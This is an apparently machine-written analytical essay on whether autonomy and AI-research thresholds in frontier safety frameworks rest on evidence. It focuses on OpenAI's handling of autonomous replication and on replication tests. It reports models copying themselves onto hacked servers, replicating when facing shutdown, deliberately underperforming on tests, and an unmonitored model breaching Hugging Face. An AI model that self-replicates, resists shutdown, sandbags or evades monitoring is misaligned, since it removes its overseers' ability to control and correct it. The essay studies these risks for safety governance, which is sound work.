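# Do autonomy and AI research thresholds in developer safety frameworks have an empirical basis?

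## What the thresholds are for and what the objection says

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states ahead of time which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year with an early version of its Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies agreed to write such documents at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea.

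Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The most familiar ones concern help a model might give a human attacker, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon. Two other kinds concern AI that acts and spreads on its own, and AI that automates AI development. Critics often say that these two kinds rest on theory and have little evidence behind them. The dispute now reaches beyond the companies, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

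### From threat model to safeguard

To set a threshold, developers first build a threat model, which is a stated causal path from an AI capability to a specific severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how they do this. Analysts may start with a catastrophe and ask how AI could contribute to it, or start with what models can do and project how that might lead to harm. They use forecasting studies, interviews with specialists, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

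Google DeepMind then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow the path. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers first set the thresholds and then design evaluations to show when a model is getting close to them. A positive result triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Others restrict what users can do with the model.

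OpenAI worries that a person with basic scientific training could make a known pathogen if a model supplied the missing expertise. It therefore sets its "High" threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model gives such a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. Developers test for this by comparing the model's answers to questions written with biologists against experts' answers, or by running trials that measure how much access to a model helps beginners. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

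The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and argues that it suits harms that have not yet happened, because it keeps a developer from adopting heavy safeguards years too early or starting on them too late. That argument holds only if the developer can recognise when the "if" condition has been met.

Capability thresholds also substitute for risk thresholds, which would limit the probability of a given amount of harm and be more useful to developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why nobody has a good risk threshold. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI lacks historical data, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Developers could use computing power as a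 proxy, since models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, but better algorithms keep weakening that link. The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise, easier to measure than risk and closer to harm than computing power, but acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls comprehensive risk models extremely difficult to build and advises starting with a small number of defined scenarios.

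All of this also applies to biological and cyber thresholds, but autonomy and AI research thresholds have even less precedent.

### Autonomy and AI research

An autonomy threshold is a capability threshold for AI that can act, survive, acquire resources or copy itself without human direction. For example, a model would reach the threshold set by Magic, a developer of coding models, if, with access to its own weights and a prompt to do so, it could keep itself running on the proceeds of cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself. An AI system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and keep running without human help is called autonomous replication. OpenAI also studies this ability, but since April 2025 it has set no High or Critical threshold for it because it judged that the ability did not meet the criteria for one.

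An AI research threshold is a capability threshold for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. In the version of its policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic placed one at the point where a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The harm is indirect, since writing good training code does not itself injure anyone. METR gives the usual reasoning that AI capabilities, including dangerous ones, might grow or spread faster than people can build oversight and safeguards. In the extreme case, which the literature calls recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

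METR lists automated AI research among the most common threat models in the frameworks, along with biological weapons and cyberattack, but finds autonomous replication in only some frameworks. Microsoft covers general autonomy and AI research under a single heading, "Advanced Autonomy", but they are different abilities. A model might manage copies of itself on a thousand rented servers and still be poor at research, while another might transform a laboratory's work without ever running outside the laboratory. Evidence for one threshold therefore gives little support to the other.

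The Frontier Model Forum does group them, as "advanced autonomous behavior threats". It says that chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats have historical precedents, but that risks from autonomous behaviour, in which it includes systems that rapidly improve themselves, are "entirely novel and lack established assessment frameworks". The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time of publication were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so most of the companies that wrote these thresholds belong to a body that has published the objection's central premise.

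### The objection in four claims

The strongest form of the objection is that autonomy and AI research thresholds are based on a story about the future, whereas regulators in aviation or nuclear power set numerical safety limits after things broke and investigators found out why. People who already found the story plausible wrote it down, chose tests they knew how to run, and set each threshold at a level that seemed about right to them. The result looks like an engineering limit and can delay a release, require expensive security or shape a legal duty, but no measurement of harm went into it.

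Four separate claims are at work in this, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Nobody has observed such a harm.
2. The path from the capability to the harm is conjecture.
3. The tests do not measure the capability that the threshold names.
4. The level at which the developer draws the line is arbitrary.

Incident records can show whether anyone has observed such a harm. But a clean record would be weaker evidence against the thresholds than it seems, because they are meant to be reached before the harm occurs. OpenAI defines its Critical level by the risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and the European Code of Practice requires at least one tier that the model in question has not yet reached. Under rules like these, some thresholds will always lie beyond what anyone has observed, whether or not the danger is real. The absence of a catastrophe counts against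 a threshold only if the threat model implies that at least a near miss should have happened by now.

That makes the path to harm more important. "Conjecture" can mean anything from a guess without evidence to a chain in which researchers have tested every step but the last. Autonomous replication can be split into steps that a laboratory can test separately, such as renting a server, earning money or copying files. The path from automated research to catastrophe is harder to divide, because it depends on the speed of a whole field and the reactions of the people in it. The Frontier Model Forum asks only that a pathway be credible, which in its usage allows for unlikely events. It admits that developers rely on "limited evidence" in judging this and must guard against becoming too speculative.

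The complaint about tests concerns proxy evaluations, which measure something easier to test than the capability a threshold names. Some substitution is unavoidable, because no developer will release a model onto the internet to see whether it can survive there. A proxy's value depends on how well it predicts the real capability, which it can overstate or understate. A model may solve tidy exercises but fail at messier real work, or it may do badly on the test because the testers gave it poor tools. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* offers the practical standard that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

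Some arbitrariness in the level of a threshold is harmless. A speed limit of 50 could as well have been 45, but that doesn't mean speed has no bearing on accidents. The charge of arbitrariness becomes serious if a developer cannot tell whether its threshold is slightly misplaced or wrong by a factor of ten. Anthropic set its threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, and the threat model alone does not explain why it didn't choose a senior one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects developers to keep revising their thresholds as society adapts to AI. These revisions are sensible if they follow new evidence, but they support the charge if developers make them for convenience.

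### Who makes it

The best-known statement of this kind came from David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. "Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025, as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. "Doomers" are people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted and endorsed the statement in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks disputed the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves every rival behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He observed that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, and that companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved take-off. He also observed that models were specialising,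 in coding or mathematics for example, although the prediction was that one model would know everything. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Sacks's statement does not mention safety frameworks or thresholds. It is good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether AI was speeding up AI research. If the same tools had made every laboratory twice as fast, the models would still have clustered and the companies would still have overtaken one another, only at shorter intervals. The harm that an AI research threshold is meant to prevent also does not require a single winner. Google DeepMind's version includes the unsafe spread of powerful models, which a crowded field might make worse. On autonomy, Sacks's closest remark was that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.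 Magic's threshold would apply to such a model anyway, because it includes cases where a person tells the model to replicate.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring article, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but hyped to a level "there's simply no evidence for". In September 2026, four months after leaving the White House post, he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the risks "can be managed". He also said that developers were responsible for making AI safe and should explain how to do it. A safety framework attempts to explain this, though CBS News does not report that he discussed one.

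The demand for testability predates developer frameworks. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, written three months before the first one appeared, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) asked of those who warn that AI could kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Capability thresholds are meant to answer that last question.

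Other optimists address self-improvement directly, and several accept more of the argument for it than Sacks did. Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, debates Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who expects recursive self-improvement within a year but still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. Narayanan doubts that the process is "that powerful", and he argues that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, considers the evidence for self-improvement and the bottlenecks equally real. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also treats self-improvement as real but denies that it leads to a fast take-off. These writers dispute that automated research would lead to an abrupt loss of control, but they do not dispute that AI could automate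 research, which matters considerably for a threshold that takes effect when it can.

Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* raises a broader doubt, arguing that stories of self-improvement and takeover have too few actors and too neat a turning point. This is a fair warning about detailed scenarios, but a scenario can be too simple and still be right about the direction of events. Executives have meanwhile become less doubtful. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that by late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. His warning is a forecast and, like Sacks's reassurance, includes no measurements.

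People who want stricter rules make much the same complaint in more detail. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, objects that Anthropic has not explained how it arrived at its thresholds, including those for AI research and autonomy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 25% for how far it defines its thresholds in numbers. It finds the company's upper AI research threshold quite precise but sees no indication of how Anthropic will measure it. These are the claims about tests and about where the thresholds are set, and the critics who make them want developers to repair the thresholds.

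They also fear the opposite of the error that worries Sacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that under most frameworks, developers compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. Each model can then pass if it is only a little more dangerous than the last, and a risk that nobody would have accepted at the outset gradually becomes normal. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep" and leaves open how to choose the baseline.

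## OpenAI's 2025 decision on autonomous replication

In April 2025 OpenAI removed autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its safeguards, saying that its threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI seems to have accepted the objection's second claim, that the path from the capability to the harm is conjecture. But it kept a threshold for AI research, which had been in the same category as replication until then. How far OpenAI accepted the claim depends on whether it held both capabilities to the same standard.

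### A single category in 2023

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December of that year. It had four categories of risk, each with four levels from Low to Critical: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "Model Autonomy". OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was High or lower.

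A model reached Medium autonomy if it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server from Amazon or completing a paid job on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Some simple coding ability also counted. The High level concerned only AI research, and meant open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. At the Critical level, any one of three abilities was enough:

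- surviving and replicating "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction;
- self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems, past the security measures then in use;
- doing AI research with full autonomy, for example by finding and confirming a method that makes computing power go twice as far.

OpenAI said that a model that had replicated or escaped would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. It also said that a model that could do research alone might set off an "intelligence explosion", or very fast recursive self-improvement. The company said it grouped risks to operate more efficiently and to keep the list of categories short.

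OpenAI also admitted that the empirical study of catastrophic risk was "nascent" and that its levels were therefore "speculative". This admission covered every category, including biological weapons and cyberattack. The company had chosen the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. OpenAI raised that standard considerably sixteen months later.

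### What version 2 changed

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divides Model Autonomy into three categories. AI Self-improvement is a Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds that require safeguards. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds. Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction, is also a Research Category. Self-exfiltration no longer has its own entry, although the cybersecurity category covers models that can hack OpenAI's infrastructure.

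OpenAI's brief explanation for the split was that self-improvement presents a distinct risk, which the company measures with different evaluations. It said the threat models for the other two are "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, but that the two justify more research and could be tracked later.

The split matters most if a model proves able to replicate. If an OpenAI model showed that it could earn money, rent servers and keep copies of itself running, the 2023 rules would have required the company to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. Under version 2, the finding alone would not require any safeguard or delay. OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category, and some of these are substantive. If testers find sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI will either find a way around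 it or assume that the model is more capable than its scores suggest. The only response listed for replication is to convert it to a Tracked Category.

OpenAI does not say what finding would prompt the conversion. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, periodically receives the latest research and judges whether the evidence is enough to recommend a change. The company also promises to improve the threat models and the science of measurement, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It makes a firmer commitment for Tracked Categories, promising to publish capability evaluations for each one with major releases.

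### The five criteria

Version 2 also introduced a test for which risks OpenAI tracks, which it based partly on a framework by Meta. A Tracked Category must meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
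3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area would produce harm on that scale.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or as that kind of attacker, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In explaining the split, OpenAI does not assess replication against these criteria or say which one it fails. "Immature" is not one of the criteria. It is closest to the first three, because a poor threat model makes it hard to show that a path exists, that it ends in severe harm, or that a test tracks it.

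Both abilities are net new. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but a program that also supports itself financially, plans, and adapts when people try to remove it would be new. No one in 2021 could have automated a laboratory's research either.

Replication arguably meets the fifth criterion better than self-improvement does. If copies of a model are running on rented machines in several countries, nobody may be able to find and stop them all. A research system runs on its developer's own computers, so a developer that notices the danger in time can switch it off. OpenAI calls self-improvement only "potentially irremediable". But a few copies discovered early might also be easy to remove, so in both cases, whether the harm is irremediable depends heavily on detection.

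It is harder to show that replication meets the plausibility and severity criteria, because copying does not cause harm on this scale by itself. A model that pays for its own servers would still have to do something else to cause thousands of deaths. In 2023, OpenAI described the path from replication to harm only as far as the loss of control.

However, the path for self-improvement has much the same gap. Version 2 gives the usual path, in which AI advances faster than oversight can follow and people may lose control of the system itself. OpenAI gave a fuller account in a September 2026 blog post, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In this account, as AI does more of the research, people struggle to monitor or direct it and lose practical control of how AI develops. AI could then become "more dangerous, less aligned, and, on the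 whole, a danger to people". This is still only a general direction, and it doesn't include a specific event that would cause thousands of deaths. In the same post, OpenAI said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

The decision is hardest to defend on measurability. When OpenAI explains why it tracks self-improvement, it calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and says the consequences could be severely harmful, but it does not call the risk measurable. It describes a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with "hard-to-predict" consequences.

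A fair defence is that these words describe a runaway process, whereas OpenAI tests a model's research skills before any such process starts. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2, that it has "mature evaluations" for all its Tracked Categories. But the criterion requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, not just skill, and it is difficult to see how anyone could confirm that they do when the harm itself is hard to predict. OpenAI also calls one of its two definitions of Critical self-improvement a "lagging indicator", which can confirm an acceleration only after it has gone on for months.

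Replication, by contrast, can be broken down into tasks that a laboratory can set. OpenAI had already named two of them, the server and the freelance job, in its 2023 Medium level. Researchers published RepliBench, a benchmark for replication, within days of version 2. Like tests of research skill, such tests do not measure the final stages of the ability. In April 2025, OpenAI may well have had better internal evaluations for self-improvement than for replication, which would be a sensible reason to treat the two differently. But the published criteria do not show a difference large enough to explain why self-improvement has thresholds and replication has none.

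### How much the definition leaves

In version 2, OpenAI defines replication narrowly, as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and scale its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether a person instructs the model to do this or the model does it on its own initiative, but the model must do all of it "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories".

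The 2023 definition had neither the harm requirement nor the exclusion, so a model met it by surviving and replicating at a profit, regardless of what else it did or which skills it used.

The exclusion removes most of the scenarios people usually have in mind. A model that hacks its way out of a data centre or pays for its servers with ransomware is using cyber capabilities. A model could therefore reach Magic's threshold, which requires it to fund itself through cybercrime, and still fall outside OpenAI's category. A model that retrains its copies to make them more capable is using self-improvement, and one that builds a pathogen is using biological capabilities.

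The remaining case is a model that obtains its own weights without hacking, perhaps because they are public or because somebody hands them over. It supports itself through freelance work or fraud, and it hires or deceives people to do physical tasks. A model skilled at deceiving people still fits this case, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in version 2. By these means alone, the model must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is conceivable, since fraud can grow very large when thousands of copies commit it at once, but it is a small part of what people fear from AI that spreads on its own.

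The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a tracked capability means any hacking at all or only hacking skill at the High level. On the second reading, considerably more would remain in the replication category, including a model that relies on stolen passwords and simple scams.

OpenAI has a good reason not to count the same danger twice. A model with High cyber capability already requires strong security and protection against misuse. Before using such a model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. If a model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category and also has Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on these additional safeguards. A model with High cyber capability that could also replicate itself would therefore still receive scrutiny.

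A less skilled model might fall short of High in every Tracked Category and still be persistent enough to copy itself, steal modest sums online and survive attempts to remove it. No threshold in version 2 would apply to it. If the definition of replication excludes models that do any hacking at all, this model wouldn't even meet that definition.

The definition may also explain some of the immaturity that OpenAI found in its threat models and gave as its reason for the decision. A path from replication to mass harm is much harder to complete if no step can involve hacking, weapons or self-improvement.

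### Concession, prioritisation or mistake

Sceptics can reasonably treat the decision as a concession to their criticism of the path from capability to harm, at least for replication. OpenAI, a leading developer, had a Critical threshold for replication, re-examined the threat models and concluded that they could not support one.

In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI writes that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized". It also kept its AI research threshold, although it had no more precedent for harm from self-improvement than from replication. Anyone who cites OpenAI's judgement against a replication threshold has to explain why its judgement in favour of a self-improvement threshold should count for less.

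The decision could also be ordinary prioritisation. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological risks supports this reading. It moved them to a Research Category at the same time, explaining that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI plainly did not consider nuclear weapons a speculative danger. Research status can therefore mean that OpenAI is badly placed to assess a risk, and the company acknowledges this about replication when it promises more work on the threat models. This reading fits the tone of the document, but it explains less well why OpenAI judged self-improvement to be measurable when its own description of that risk seems to fail the test.

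Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the decision was a mistake. He accepted that autonomy and replication are distinct threats but thought it "very clearly not true" that they were too immature to track. He argued that autonomy was improving rapidly and took RepliBench as a sign that models were close to replicating. His deeper objection was that OpenAI would act only on dangers for which it could state a plausible, measurable path to harm. He called the policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" doomed, above all for replication. A capable system may find a route that its developers did not think of. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", which he regarded as a separate threat category in the 2023 version.

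RepliBench provides evidence about what models can do, but OpenAI's stated doubt was about how replication leads to severe harm. That doubt could remain even if a model passed every replication test, so RepliBench does not settle the matter as easily as he suggests. The loss of "unknown unknowns" also matters less than it seems, because OpenAI never gave them levels or safeguards. In 2023 the term referred to a process of looking for new risks and adding categories when necessary, and the periodic reviews in version 2 serve some of the same purpose.

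OpenAI's best answer to the wider criticism is how it chooses safeguards. It identifies the plausible ways a harm could happen, picks a safeguard for each, and decides how to measure whether the safeguard works. Without an account of the harm, a developer can't tell which safeguards are relevant or when they are good enough. It also can't stop work over every danger it can't rule out. A Research Category lets OpenAI list a serious concern before it can describe it more precisely.

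This is a good answer when nobody can describe the danger. Replication is different because OpenAI had described it in a single line in 2023, and because several protections apply before a model escapes. Securing the weights, isolating the model from the internet and monitoring what it does all make escape harder, so a developer can justify them without a complete theory of the eventual harm. The case for early action is also stronger if escape is hard to reverse, a view OpenAI held in 2023 and has not withdrawn.

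Prioritisation probably explains OpenAI's decision, but Mowshowitz is right about its main weakness. The company could have kept a modest threshold that required more security and monitoring once a model could replicate under test conditions. Instead, it left open only the possibility of adding a category later, and did not state what evidence would lead it to do so.

### The framework in 2026

Autonomy returned to OpenAI's rules in May 2026 through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's statute and the European Code of Practice. One of the framework's four areas of risk is "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers, and its examples for the highest include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures",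 which is close to the old idea of replication.

Two features make this broader than the 2025 category. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also does not exclude models with cyber skills. Yet the top tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects and that monitoring cannot reliably catch. A model could probably replicate long before it reached that tier. OpenAI adds that its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, so a year after version 2 it still separated self-improvement from other loss-of-control risks. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious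 risks.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was revising its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, says the company tightened its safeguards because an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because the forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* more mildly describes a plan to "evolve" the framework, so the scale of the revision is uncertain.

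Both developments concerned cyber skills, and neither report mentions replication. The incident gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry about moves that nobody has described. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

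In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It seems not to have done so. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one it had applied. OpenAI appears to have published no new version by 1 December 2026, leaving replication a Research Category.

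OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a limit would apply to a model that nobody could monitor, even if nobody could say what harm it might do, which would meet part of Mowshowitz's objection. But it would also rely on a more distant proxy, because perplexity does not directly measure whether a model can replicate or whether people can control it.

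## What tests and incidents show about autonomous replication

OpenAI's doubt in 2025 was about how replication would lead to mass harm, but whether a model can replicate is easier to study. Researchers have tested parts of this ability since 2023 and the whole sequence, in simplified form, since 2026. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested also acted against real organisations, which gave the first substantial evidence from outside the laboratory.

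### The abilities that replication needs

To replicate without help, a model needs computing power, and usually money to pay for it, because large models run on expensive processors. It also needs a set of weights to copy. It has to move them to a new machine, install the software that runs them, and start the copy. The copy then has to stay online when a bill falls due, a machine fails or somebody tries to delete it.

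These steps are harder for some models than for others. The weights of a closed model such as GPT-5 sit on its developer's servers, so the model would have to steal them, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen. It also matters whether a person starts the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who deliberately releases a self-spreading agent from an agent that spreads on its own initiative. The person can supply the weights, the first machine and the instruction, which an agent acting alone has to manage without.

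Testers mostly measure the steps separately, because a model loose on the internet might defraud real people or be hard to remove. Separate tests are also more informative while models are weak. If a model fails at the first of four steps, a complete test gives no information about the other three, but separate tests show which abilities are missing and how quickly each one improves. However, testers give the model a clean start at every step, so it never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes, and the tests don't show whether it can get from one step to the next.

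### Tests of the parts, 2023 to 2025

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, ran the first well-known tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" and tested four agents, built by connecting language models to simple tools, on twelve relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that this result could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, partly because further training might make even existing models much more competent.

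In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, made the far stronger claim that two models could already replicate themselves. OpenAI and Google had given their own flagship models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, and the Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methods. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine of ten. In one scenario, the model had to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, it had to make a copy that would go on to make further copies. The models dealt with some obstacles nobody had prepared them for by stopping conflicting programs or restarting the system.

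With only ten trials, the percentages are rough. Five successes out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. A larger problem is that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them tools, prompts and a planning component through which they could operate the computer. The models did not have to earn money, obtain a machine or steal weights. The Fudan team therefore showed that openly available models could copy themselves in 2024 if people supplied everything else. In the team's 2025 follow-up, Air and colleagues report that a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70% of attempts, again with direct access to the target machine. The term "red line" suggests that the models could now spread without people, which neither experiment tested.

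The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench in April 2025. The benchmark covers more of the steps in autonomous replication, with 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining weights, copying onto new computers, and persisting there. Tasks include getting past the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations when measured by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

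Pass@10 counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the pass@10 score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a score of 50% requires a *p* of only about 7%. Pass@10 suits steps that an agent can easily retry, such as configuring a server. It is too generous for steps where failure has consequences. For example, a bank that catches a forged identity may close the account and alert others.

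AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them.

AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because they would have to complete the steps in order without being noticed. It also saw no model spontaneously try to replicate. Both findings qualify the 60% figure, which people often quote without them. But AISI based them on models released up to October 2025, and models improved quickly at the copying step after that.

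### Tests of the whole sequence in 2026

Air, Volkov and their colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested several of the steps in sequence in May 2026. They gave an agent one prompt and a vulnerable server on an isolated network, and nobody intervened during a run. The agent had to find the server's weakness, break in, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

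The researchers excluded runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable in a test of ability, but it removed 46 of GPT-5.4's 82 runs.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
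| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude models had no trouble breaking into these easy targets. Opus 4 took control every time but then usually failed to transfer the weights or get the copy running. Opus 4.6 did both in most runs. The success rate for OpenAI's models also rose, from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. At least under these conditions, a model released within nine months of Opus 4 had largely overcome the copying problem that AISI identified in 2025.

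The Claude and GPT figures are for installing Qwen3.5-122B, because those models had no access to their own weights. A chain of infections that Opus 4.6 started would therefore continue at Qwen's much lower success rate. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and they could also pass the task on. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into three more machines in turn, in the United States, Finland and India, and left a working copy on each, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would work.

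Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were much easier than real ones. Each server had a single simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where a real server would rarely keep them. The agent did not have to find its target. Every target had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, called such environments "soft jelly in many cases", quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

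The researchers had also told the models to replicate, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out. This matters a good deal for the fear that an agent will escape on its own, but much less for a capability threshold, which concerns ability, or for the risk that someone will release such an agent on purpose.

In October 2026, Anthropic examined the size problem by asking whether a model could avoid data centres and spread through cheap, often badly secured household devices. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the five steps its researchers studied: finding a target, gaining the right to run code on it, transferring the weights, getting the model to run there, and starting again from the new device.

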